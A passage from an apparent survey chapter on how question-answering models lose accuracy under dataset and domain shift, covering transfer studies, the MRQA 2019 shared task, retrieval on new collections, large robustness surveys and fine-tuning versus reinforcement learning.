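Talmor and Berant point to three differences between datasets: the language of the documents, the language of the questions, and the kind of reasoning that the questions demand. They measure how close two datasets are by how well models transfer in both directions:

$$F(1,2) = \frac{P_{12}}{P_2} + \frac{P_{21}}{P_1}$$

Here *P*₁₂ is the score of a model trained on dataset 1 and tested on dataset 2, and *P*₂ is the score of a model trained and tested on dataset 2. For SQuAD and NewsQA, the table gives 31.8/46.0 + 60.4/78.0, or about 1.47. SearchQA and TriviaQA with web snippets are more similar, at 1.63. The value for SQuAD and SearchQA is only 0.46.

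Talmor and Berant drew a map of the datasets, using these values as forces that pull datasets together. Datasets with web snippets cluster in one region, and those with crowdworkers' questions cluster in another. Because the map is made from the transfer scores, it can summarize them but can't explain them. SearchQA and TriviaQA share both their trivia questions and their web snippets, so either could be the reason they are close together.

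One comparison in the paper holds the questions fixed. TriviaQA's questions come with three sets of documents: Wikipedia pages, Google snippets and Bing snippets. On the Google snippets, a model trained on them scored 60.7, while a model trained on the Wikipedia pages scored 48.4. On the Wikipedia pages, the Wikipedia model scored 50.1 and the Google model 43.3. Scores fell much less between the two search engines, and on Bing snippets the Google model even scored half a point higher than the Bing model. With the same questions, switching between encyclopedia pages and web snippets lowered scores by roughly 7 to 12 points, far less than the 43.8 points between SQuAD and SearchQA, where the questions change too.

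The wording of questions can matter even more. The HotpotQA model scored 10.2 on WikiHop, against 52.9 for a model trained on WikiHop. Both datasets ask questions that require combining several Wikipedia paragraphs, but WikiHop's questions are pairs of an entity and a relation from a database rather than sentences.

Pretraining on general text improves transfer between some datasets but not others. For models trained on NewsQA and tested on SQuAD, replacing DocQA with BERT raised the score from 41.9 to 60.4. For models trained on SQuAD and tested on SearchQA, it lowered the score from 9.5 to 8.4. Talmor and Berant suspect that BERT helps most when the documents resemble its pretraining text, which included Wikipedia.

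Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained a separate BERT model on each of five datasets, including questions that the passage does not answer, and tested every model on all five. On each dataset, the model trained on it scored highest. For instance, the SQuAD model got 41.1 F1 on NewsQA, while the NewsQA model got 60.1. More of the models answered a question correctly when more of its words also appeared in the passage. But when a question was unanswerable, fewer models identified it as such if it shared more words with the passage. Part of what models transfer between datasets may therefore be word matching. This is a correlation, and questions that share words with the passage may also be easier for other reasons.

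### Mixed training data and examples from the target

A mixture of datasets might prepare a model for all others when no single dataset does. Talmor and Berant trained a model on 15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets, again 75,000 in all, and tested it on the five smaller datasets. On average, it came within 3.7% of the model trained on the best single source. This makes a mixture useful, because someone facing a new dataset does not know in advance which source will work best.

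Increasing the mixture from 37,000 examples to 375,000 improved scores by a further 26% on average. Much of this gain came from DROP, a dataset about quantities, where the score rose from 6.3 to 11.3. Scores on the other four datasets improved by about 13% on average, and the WikiHop score rose by only one point.

Training on a modest number of examples from the target dataset raised scores far more. Talmor and Berant took models trained on one dataset and trained them further on up to 15,000 examples from another. The SQuAD model's score on NewsQA rose from 31.8 to 41.2. Training on the NewsQA examples alone gave 37.9, so SQuAD contributed about 3 points of the final score. On WikiHop, the best score among models first trained on another dataset rose from 12.6 to 50.6, but training on WikiHop's examples alone gave 52.9. BERT was evidently already able to do the task but had not been trained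 on questions in that form.

### The MRQA 2019 shared task

Fisch and colleagues used this design for a competition. Ten teams had three months to train systems on six datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions) and could use no other question-answering data. The organisers then tested the systems on twelve further datasets. Teams had some development examples from six of these and did not know what the other six were.

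The following table gives average F1 for the organisers' BERT-Large baseline and the systems whose makers described them.

| System | Pretrained network | Six training datasets | Twelve held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| HLTC (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
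| Adv. Train (42Maru and Samsung) | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | BERT-Base | 71.1 | 56.1 |

The winner, D-Net, beat the baseline by 10.7 points on the held-out datasets and by 7.8 on the training datasets. Systems that did well on the training datasets generally did well on the held-out ones too.

The difference between the last two columns reflects the difficulty of the datasets as well as the shift, and the twelve held-out datasets vary enormously in difficulty. D-Net scored 89.0 on one whose questions come from templates and whose passages average 30 tokens, but only 53.5 on RACE, which consists of English exams for Chinese high-school students with the multiple-choice options removed. It also scored higher on the six secret datasets (76.1) than on the six for which it had development examples (68.9),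 because the secret datasets were easier.

The choice of pretrained network made the most visible difference. The top three systems all used XLNet, and the organisers credit the switch from BERT with a large gain on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Other factors also mattered, since CLER used BERT-Large and still finished 4.3 points above the baseline. CLER combined three trained copies of its model, and both teams that combined models this way reported modest gains.

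How teams sampled the training data also affected their results. The Delphi team found that models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA did poorly on the other datasets, and that using fewer examples from those two raised the overall score. The HLTC team found that shuffling all six datasets together worked better than training on them one after another.

Delphi also improved on the baseline by training on negative examples. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so these systems cut a long passage into overlapping pieces, many of which do not contain the answer. The baseline trained only on pieces that contained the answer, while Delphi also trained on some that did not, with "no answer" as the correct response. This raised F1 by up to 1.5 points on the held-out datasets with development examples and by up to 4 points on the training datasets, so it improved ordinary accuracy at least as much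 as robustness.

Methods aimed more directly at generalization achieved less. The 42Maru and Samsung team used domain-adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict which dataset a question came from, based on the question-answering model's internal representations. The question-answering model is trained to make that prediction fail, in the hope that it will rely only on features that all datasets share. The method added 1.9 F1 to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large, and it lowered the score on three of the twelve datasets. The Delphi team also tried rewording the training data by translating it into another language and back, but dropped the idea because it did not help. Additional training on judging whether one sentence follows from another added 0.7 F1 to CLER but did not improve D-Net's best model.

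Fisch and colleagues then tested whether the baseline merely lacked exposure to the new datasets. They fine-tuned it separately on 674 to 2,948 development examples from each of six held-out datasets and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. If this had been enough to match D-Net, the problem would have been a lack of variety in the training data, not a weakness of the model. The baseline's average rose by 4.6 F1 to about 62, while D-Net scored 68.9 on the same tests without that fine-tuning. The baseline caught up on only one dataset, which was made from templates. A thousand or two examples therefore did not make up for a weaker pretrained network. Talmor and Berant's larger gains don't conflict with this result, because they came from up to 15,000 examples.

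### The MRQA systems on SQuADShifts

The competition could not show whether training on six datasets makes a model less sensitive to a change of source text alone. Miller and colleagues tested this on their own test sets, but only five of the MRQA systems would run. The table compares three of the five, each with the SQuAD-only model whose F1 score on SQuAD is closest to its own.

| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
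|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Six datasets | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD | 94.6 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | Six datasets | 93.4 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq | SQuAD | 93.3 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| HierAtt | Six datasets | 87.8 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 75.7 |
| BERT-Compound | SQuAD | 87.8 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 73.6 |

Delphi is clearly above the trend line on Reddit and Amazon. The two-point line from the previous section predicts a score of about 85 on Amazon, so Delphi's effective robustness there is nearly +3. None of the six training datasets contains forum posts or product reviews, so Delphi's advantage did not come from training on those kinds of text.

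Miller and colleagues give two slightly inconsistent descriptions of the remaining systems. In the text, they say that many of the models trained on more data fall near the same line as the SQuAD models, with little or no gain in robustness. In the caption to their graph, they say that robustness increased on every test set, especially for the stronger models. The paired scores suggest that the other two systems also have a small advantage, between 0.4 and 2.6 points. But this comparison is crude, because it matches each system with only one other model and individual models can fall several points from the line. The 0.4-point difference is also within the sampling error.

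Even Delphi's advantage may come from its sampling and negative examples rather than the additional datasets. The pretrained network alone does not explain Delphi's scores, since XLNet-123, a SQuAD entry that also starts from XLNet, got 84.9 on Reddit and 85.7 on Amazon. Delphi still lost almost 7 points on each source, while the human annotators lost about 3.

### Systems that must find their own passages

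In all these tests, the model receives the text it must search for the answer. In open-domain question answering, a retriever first searches a large collection for relevant passages, and a reader then answers from those passages. Changing the collection can make either part less accurate.

Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, trained such systems on Wikipedia, using Natural Questions and a set of yes-or-no questions, and tested them on seven other datasets. SearchQA also uses Wikipedia as its collection, but the other six use different sources, including biomedical articles, the programming forum Stack Overflow, news and Japanese statutes. Losses were severe where the collection was least like Wikipedia. F1 was 10.2 on questions about Stack Overflow and 6.1 on CliCR, which asks about clinical case reports.

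The usual measure of retrieval missed many failures. It counts a search as successful if the answer string occurs anywhere in the top 100 passages, and on Stack Overflow about 83% of searches passed. For each dataset, Dua and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers where the search had counted as successful. In about 65% of them, the passage contained the answer string but did not answer the question. One such passage, retrieved for a question about the name of the president's office, described a tunnel connecting the Oval Office to another part of the White House.

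The ranking of retrievers also changed. Spider, a neural retriever, was the best of four on the Wikipedia questions, but its accuracy fell by about 40% on NewsQA and 28% on the Stack Overflow questions. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question and needs no training, was the most competitive across all the new collections. One cause was that the usual sense of a word can differ between collections. In a question about what is produced in the "plants" of three Indian towns, the word means power stations, its usual sense in Wikipedia questions of this kind but not in biomedical articles.

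Dua and colleagues also tried to predict, from 100 labelled examples, which datasets a system could adapt to easily. They tested whether the retriever and reader trained on the source dataset could pick out correct passages and answers better than uniform guessing. They then used the results to sort the datasets by whether the inputs, the answers given the inputs, or both had shifted. Training on artificial questions made from the new collection, with no labelled examples, raised F1 by an average of 8.5 points where only one had shifted and 3.5 points where both had. The pattern is plausible but rests on three datasets with one kind of shift and two with both.

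The researchers used eight labelled examples to prompt a language model with 540 billion parameters to write sentences about passages from the new collection, then turned those sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions for training. F1 rose from 10.2 to 34.2 on Stack Overflow and from 6.1 to 19.4 on CliCR. Asking the large model directly, without documents, worked better on two trivia datasets but gave an F1 of only 8.7 on NewsQA, compared with 23.4 for the small adapted reader.

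Recent systems use large language models as readers, but training on one collection still does not reliably carry over to another. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) tests two methods on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Both methods search only when the language model's own probabilities show uncertainty, and neither was more accurate than the same model without search. In *RVR* (2026), a retriever fine-tuned on one dataset did worse on two others than it had before fine-tuning, which the paper tentatively attributes to domain shift. A second retriever, trained on the same dataset to find what the first search had missed, improved results on one of the two new datasets and slightly worsened them on the other.

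*TRIO* (2026) uses PubMedQA to compare systems otherwise applied to multi-step questions over Wikipedia. The larger version of TRIO, the paper's own system, scored 0.766, while Search-R1, a reasoning-based system, scored 0.568. Iter-RetGen, which alternates between searching and writing, scored 0.716, above the smaller version of TRIO at 0.666. These results show that accuracy on an unfamiliar collection depends heavily on the choice of system, but they don't measure how much accuracy each system lost in the move from Wikipedia.

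### Attributing a loss to a cause

Training on one dataset and testing on another can show the effect of changes that a rebuilt test leaves out, such as questions that require two documents or text that a search engine supplies. These changes reduce accuracy far more than a move from Wikipedia to newspapers does.

Datasets differ in several ways at once, so this kind of comparison cannot isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. For example, a model trained on SQuAD scores 43.8 points lower on SearchQA than a model trained on SearchQA, and several differences could contribute to that gap. SearchQA uses *Jeopardy!* clues, which are statements rather than questions. Its documents are strings of snippets, usually too long for BERT to read in one piece, so the model must also choose between answers from different pieces. Its answers are short quiz responses, which SQuAD's conventions for marking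 answers may not fit. Adding more datasets to the comparison does not separate these explanations, because each new dataset also differs in several ways.

When Dua and colleagues pooled the passages from all their collections into one index, Spider's accuracy on its familiar questions fell by about 15%. The pool differed from Wikipedia in subject, style and passage length. After they removed passages shorter than 50 words, accuracy returned to its original level. Spider had been picking out short passages, so most of the loss came from passage length and very little from the new text's subject or style.

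## Comparing hundreds of models: which training choices reduce the loss

The transfer studies ran a few models on many combinations of datasets. To find out whether some kinds of model lose less accuracy than others, researchers have to keep the datasets fixed and vary the models. Awadalla and colleagues did this with over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their in-distribution (ID) test was SQuAD's public development set. The 15 out-of-distribution (OOD) tests were the four SQuADShifts sets and eleven datasets from the MRQA shared task, including NewsQA, SearchQA, BioASQ and DROP.

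Almost every model scored lower on the other 15 datasets than on SQuAD. The drop was largest for the fully fine-tuned models, which also had the best SQuAD scores. Effective robustness is how far a model's average F1 on the other datasets exceeds the value predicted from its SQuAD F1 by the trend line for fully fine-tuned models.

### Ways of fitting a model to SQuAD

All these models started from pretraining on general text. They differed in how the researchers then prepared them to answer questions:

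| Method | Weights that change | SQuAD examples | Compared with the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, span prediction | All, plus a new output layer | Whole training set | On it (the baseline) |
| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | A small added or selected set | Whole training set | No clear gain over tuning all weights |
| RXF, FreeLB | All | Whole training set | On it |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, span prediction | All, plus a new output layer | 16 to 1,024 | Close to it |
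| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | All, no new layer | 16 to 1,024 | Above it |
| In-context learning | None | 1 or 4, in the prompt | Well above it |
| Zero-shot prompting | None | None | Well above it |

In span prediction, the new output layer scores each word of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. In prompt fine-tuning, the model writes the answer as text, much as it did during pretraining. Models fine-tuned this way on the whole training set were also somewhat more robust than span-prediction models. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that keeping the pretrained model's way of producing text preserves some of its robustness.

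### Choices that made little difference

**Architecture.** The survey includes encoder-only models such as BERT, which read the whole text at once, decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which predict one word after another, and encoder-decoder models such as T5. Models of all three types followed the same trend when they used span prediction.

**Size.** Awadalla and colleagues compared model sizes within the BERT family and within the GPT-2 family to keep the pretraining text constant. The number of parameters was not strongly related to effective robustness. Larger models still usually score higher on SQuAD, and therefore on the other datasets too.

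**Adapters and LoRA.** Parameter-efficient methods freeze most of the network, so one might expect them to preserve more of what it learned from general text. LoRA, for example, leaves a weight matrix *W* untouched and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

LoRA trains a correction to *W* that is the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adapters are small layers inserted into the frozen network, and prefix tuning learns a few vectors that precede the input. None of these methods was noticeably more or less robust than changing every weight, so a small correction can evidently make a model as dependent on SQuAD as a large one does.

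**RXF and FreeLB** were designed to make fine-tuned models more robust. RXF adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and penalizes the model if its output changes. FreeLB finds small shifts in those numbers that increase the error, and trains the model on the shifted inputs. Neither method helped on the 15 datasets. One likely reason is that both protect against small changes to a training example, while a Reddit post differs from a Wikipedia paragraph in much larger ways. Awadalla and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of these methods used few comparison models and little question answering.

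A training change aimed at a specific weakness has done better. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) presents a different loss function for models trained on SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions. On one out-of-domain set of such questions, F1 rose by 18.4 points on average, and the overall score across answerable and unanswerable questions rose from 65.5 to 71.2. With ordinary training, models that got better at SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions got worse at the out-of-domain ones. The method addresses when a model should decline to answer, which is a different problem from finding an answer in unfamiliar text.

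### Ten points on SQuAD, none elsewhere

The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. The in-context model therefore has much higher effective robustness without being any better on new sources.

Fine-tuning on SQuAD may teach a model both how to find answers in a passage and how much of a phrase SQuAD's crowdworkers usually marked. Learning the crowdworkers' conventions adds many points on SQuAD but fewer on datasets with other conventions, and a model that has seen only four examples has had little chance to learn them. If so, in-context models appear robust partly because their SQuAD scores are low, as happened with image classifiers whose in-distribution test set did not match their training data. Alternatively, fine-tuning may overwrite something useful that the model learned from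 general text. F1 scores alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

The few-shot experiments fit both readings. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples, doubling the number each time. As the number grew, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. The OOD scores may still have risen, but more slowly than the line predicts. The two largest few-shot models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, both with more than a billion parameters, were more robust than the others. They also differed from many of the others in architecture, so the survey can't show whether size or architecture was responsible.

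The in-context models also saw far less SQuAD data than the fine-tuned ones, at most four examples compared with tens of thousands. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, for example to reversed versions of a given fact, although fine-tuning succeeded on some reversals. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages defined by formal rules and finds that they did almost equally well out of distribution. Neither experiment changed the source of a question-answering test, so it is unclear how much of the in-context advantage in the survey comes from the method and how much from seeing less of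 SQuAD.

The researchers also cut the test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the in-context models. This matters little for SQuAD's short passages, but the average passage in NewsQA or TriviaQA is about three or four times as long as the limit. If the cut removed the answer from many of these passages, the in-context models' OOD average understates what they could do.

### SearchQA and DROP

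Awadalla and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern on most of the 15 datasets as in the average. On new Wikipedia articles, all models lay close to the diagonal of equal scores, as in the original SQuADShifts study. Two other datasets did not follow the pattern.

SearchQA pairs quiz clues with search-engine snippets. For fine-tuned models, a gain on SQuAD brought a smaller gain on SearchQA than on the other datasets. The zero-shot and in-context models also lost their advantage on SearchQA, except for GPT-J and the largest model, OPT with 175 billion parameters. The 200-token limit may have hurt the in-context models, because SearchQA's strings of snippets are long. But the limit is probably not the whole explanation, since the zero-shot models lost their advantage too and the paper mentions no such limit for their prompts.

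DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with numbers in a Wikipedia passage. Below about 70 F1 on SQuAD, models with higher SQuAD scores did little better on DROP, but above 70 the DROP scores of fine-tuned models rose quickly. A line fitted only to weak models would therefore have predicted DROP scores that were too low for strong ones. The average over 15 datasets hides both cases. It also gives RACE, with 674 questions, the same weight as SearchQA, with 16,980.

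### Varying size and pretraining data separately

Researchers who survey existing models can't control how those models were built. BERT, T5 and GPT-2 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, and the effects of these two differences could cancel out. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* by comparing models that differ in only one respect.

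They wanted to know whether a model that needs fewer training examples to reach a given ID score also scores higher OOD. A model that has seen little of the training dataset might have picked up fewer of its peculiarities. To compare models at equal ID scores, they trained each one on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. If model A gets 80 on the ID test after 2,000 examples and model B gets 80 after 500, B is more sample-efficient, and it is also more robust if its OOD score at that point is higher than A's.

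Liu and colleagues tested the effect of model size with five versions of BERT, from 2 layers to 24. They tested the effect of pretraining data with versions of RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. The question-answering tests came from SQuAD, SQuADShifts, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and BioASQ. Larger models and models with more pretraining needed fewer examples, but neither change noticeably affected average robustness in extractive question answering.

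Individual datasets differed from the average here too. Models trained on SQuAD and tested on BioASQ, whose passages come from biomedical articles, did become more robust with more pretraining text. General text may include some biomedical vocabulary that SQuAD lacks, though the experiment did not test this. The results also concern only the amount of text, up to a modest billion tokens. They do not show the effect of more varied text, which is one of the main differences between the pretraining of BERT and that of recent language models.

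Liu and colleagues also found evidence against a general advantage for zero-shot use, but in tasks other than question answering. They tested prompting only on sentiment analysis (whether a review is positive) and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), because BERT-style models are poorly suited to writing out extracted answers. In these tasks, zero-shot models lay on or below the trend of models fine-tuned with prompts. Fine-tuning with prompts was at first more robust than standard fine-tuning, but the advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. These results don't contradict the question-answering survey, but they limit how far one can extend it to other tasks.

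In one of their sentiment tests, larger models were less robust. Models trained on single sentences from film reviews had to judge whole reviews. Larger models were more accurate on the sentences but not on the reviews, so their effective robustness was lower. The difficulty was the length of the text, which greater model size did not help with.

Both groups used SQuAD as a reference dataset, and Awadalla and colleagues used no other. They acknowledge that training on Wikipedia questions may not be the best preparation for other sources, and the transfer studies had already shown that the choice of training dataset matters a great deal. Factors that make no difference after training on SQuAD could matter after training on another dataset, such as TriviaQA. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that the shifts in earlier studies were often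 too mild and introduced BOSS, a benchmark with harder ones. But BOSS also uses SQuAD as its reference for extractive question answering, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Most models in the 350-model survey were trained only once, though when Awadalla and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large six times with different random settings, its average robustness hardly changed.

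### Contracts, medical articles and technical support

The models on the SQuAD trend line mostly kept their ranking on newspapers and reviews. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (Sengupta, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested a few of the same older models on specialist text, where the ranking did not hold. All the models in the study were trained only on SQuAD. The test sets were DuoRC (film plots), COVID-QA (medical articles), CUAD (legal contracts) and TechQA (technical support). The table gives F1 for three of the models, and the average length in characters of the reference answers and of RoBERTa's answers.

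| Test set | Reference length | RoBERTa's length | BiDAF, F1 | BERT, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 19 | 18 | 76.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| DuoRC | 14 | 14 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| COVID-QA | 93 | 26 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| CUAD | 120 | 20 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| TechQA | 157 | 27 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

The three models keep their SQuAD order on DuoRC, where answers are short. On CUAD and TechQA the order reverses, with BiDAF, from 2016, first and RoBERTa last. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to answer length. RoBERTa and BERT still select the kind of short phrases that score well on SQuAD, even though the reference answers in CUAD and TechQA are whole clauses or instructions.

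Answer length can explain only part of the loss. If RoBERTa always chose 20 characters from inside the correct 120-character answer, its precision would be 1, its recall about 1/6 and its F1 roughly 28, counting characters instead of words for simplicity. Its actual F1 on CUAD was 7.7, so it must often have selected text outside the correct answer as well.

BiDAF's lead in F1 is also poor evidence that it understands contracts better. Its answers on CUAD average 5,261 characters, about 44 times the length of the references. An answer that long would have an F1 of only about 4 even if it contained the whole reference, so BiDAF's score probably comes from a minority of shorter answers. BERT has the highest exact match (EM) on CUAD at 7.7, followed by BiDAF at 5.1 and RoBERTa at 4.0. On TechQA, none of the three has an EM above 0.7. The change in ranking under F1 does show that a SQuAD ranking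 may not hold when the form of the answers changes.

Sengupta and colleagues also examined whether models distinguish the specialist and everyday senses of a word, such as "party" in a contract and at a birthday, by comparing the models' internal representations of the word in different sentences. For Falcon, a large decoder-only model, the similarity was at least 0.97 whether or not the senses matched. The researchers connect this to how Falcon splits words into pieces. But these uniformly high values may just reflect how Falcon's representations are scaled, and the comparison does not link them to wrong answers.

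### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2022 or earlier. Researchers now more often start from a large language model that can already answer questions and tune it for a particular use. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. The reward can be as simple as 1 for an exact match with a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

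Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tuned on the same data, from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested the models on those two datasets and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Some versions could search Wikipedia, and the rest answered without searching. The EM averages below come from the published scores for the 7-billion-parameter models.

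| Training | Search | Two training datasets | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15.9 | 19.0 |
| Supervised | No | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| None | Yes | 32.4 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 45.7 | 42.1 |

Without search, supervised training and reinforcement learning brought almost the same gain on the familiar datasets. On the other five, supervised training slightly lowered the average, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 9 points. Because the two models score almost equally on the familiar datasets, their scores on the other five can be compared directly, without a trend line. The smaller 3-billion-parameter models show a similar difference. Supervised training scored 21.8 on the familiar datasets and 16.0 on the others, while reinforcement learning scored 21.4 and 23.5. At this size, however, supervised training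 slightly raised the average on the other datasets.

Two of the five datasets, TriviaQA and Bamboogle, account for more than three quarters of the difference at 7 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the score fell from 40.8 to 35.4 with supervised training and rose to 53.9 with reinforcement learning. Bamboogle has only 125 questions.

The training methods differ in more than their learning rule. The model trained by reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before it answers. The supervised model copies short answers from the datasets, so it had probably not practised such reasoning. Asking the untuned model to reason did not help, and its average on the five datasets was 12.1. But practice in reasoning and giving a short final answer may still account for much of the benefit.

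*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites a similar result from Med-RLVR, an experiment in which reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 8 points on out-of-distribution medical multiple-choice questions. The claim that supervised training memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes became influential after experiments with a card game and a navigation task. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that many of the comparisons supporting it used short training, data of uneven quality or small, early models. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), ordinary supervised training can match or exceed reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable. The Qwen2.5 comparison is open to this objection, since short answers without reasoning may be poor training data for a model that could reason.

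### Search agents on unfamiliar questions

The version of Search-R1 that can search gained 13.3 points over the untuned model with search on the two training datasets and 12.5 points on the other five, so nearly all the improvement carried over. However, the model searches the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia in all seven tests, so its success on the other five datasets is little evidence of how well it would search medical articles or a company's files.

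The datasets that count as "out-of-domain" also vary between studies. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) keeps Search-R1's division, while *LoongReflect* (2026) trains on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and treats Natural Questions as out-of-domain. The two papers' out-of-domain averages therefore cover different tests.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared four ways of training such agents by reinforcement learning, using 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They also tested the agents on PopQA and Bamboogle, which were not in the training data. With Qwen3-8B and its usual format for search commands, Search-R1's simple reward for a correct final answer was best on all three training datasets. But IGPO, which also rewards each search for making the correct answer more likely, led on PopQA by 1.8 points, and GiGPO led on Bamboogle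 by 5 points. Both leads are too small for firm conclusions, and Bamboogle is a small dataset.

A larger reversal occurred with an older base model, Qwen2.5-7B. IGPO scored 21.6 points lower than Search-R1 on average across the three training datasets but 2 points higher on PopQA. The IGPO agent had learned to search exactly once per question, which is often enough for PopQA's simple factual questions, whereas questions in the training datasets require facts from several articles. A model can therefore appear robust because the new test doesn't require a skill it failed to learn.

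The document collection mattered more than the training method. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 Wikipedia collection lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory, and so was rewarded for searches that had found nothing useful. Restoring the missing documents for training raised average EM by 2 to 6 points and moved Search-R1 from third to first among the four methods. The averages cover both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, but the restored documents belong to the three familiar ones, so the benefit may be smaller on unfamiliar datasets such as PopQA and Bamboogle.

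### When tuning on one source harms another

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, suspected that training on reference answers does damage because they are worded differently from what the model would write. They tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on a version of Natural Questions that includes unanswerable questions. The model trained on its own answer if it was correct. Otherwise it reworded the reference answer and trained on that, using the original reference only if the rewording failed. The model's own answers made up 66% of the training answers, and its rewordings about 26%.

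Ordinary supervised training lowered accuracy even on Natural Questions, from 64.7 to 60.0, while the new method raised it to 67.1. A language model judged these answers, and its judgments matched people's on 86% of a sample. On four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, the average fell from 64.6 to 58.8 with ordinary training but only to 62.1 with the new method. More than half of the ordinary method's loss came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. These benchmarks use different tasks, not the same task on a new source, but the result suggests that the wording of the training answers affects how much a model loses elsewhere. As in the earlier survey, LoRA did not prevent the loss.

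Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests of many kinds, can have a similar drawback. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models did better than instruction-tuned ones on MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. Part of such a difference can come from the prompt. On a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned models were far behind the base models when the prompt had no worked examples, but matched or beat them when it included some.

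Tuning on one specialist source can also help with a related one. In *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), LoRA training of the small Qwen3-1.7B model on English-language medical exam questions raised accuracy by 5.2% on Chinese ones and 3.8% on Indian ones, probably because the three exams share much of their subject matter. In *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), the effect on a second source depended on the measure and on which model wrote the training questions. Tuning a Qwen3 model on questions that a Qwen model had generated from Panasonic's technical reports raised its accuracy on Panasonic questions from 28% to 42%. On another industrial benchmark, accuracy fell from 34% to 27%, but one version of F1 rose from 66% to 74%. When Claude wrote the training questions instead, the trade-off between the two measures was reversed.

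Some of the harm may come from models learning to rely on the supplied text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tuned on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Including more passages in the training examples made the models more accurate when the test passages supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when there was no passage or the passage contradicted it. A model tuned on reliable passages could therefore do well on a new source with equally reliable text and badly on one where the search often returns misleading documents.

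## Synthetic perturbations compared with natural shift

Building a test set from a new source, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuADShifts, is slow and expensive. Altering passages or questions that already have reference answers is much cheaper, and a program can do most of it. If researchers could use such a test to predict how much accuracy models will lose on newspapers or reviews, or at least which models will lose less, they could often do without the new data.

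### A distracting sentence in the passage

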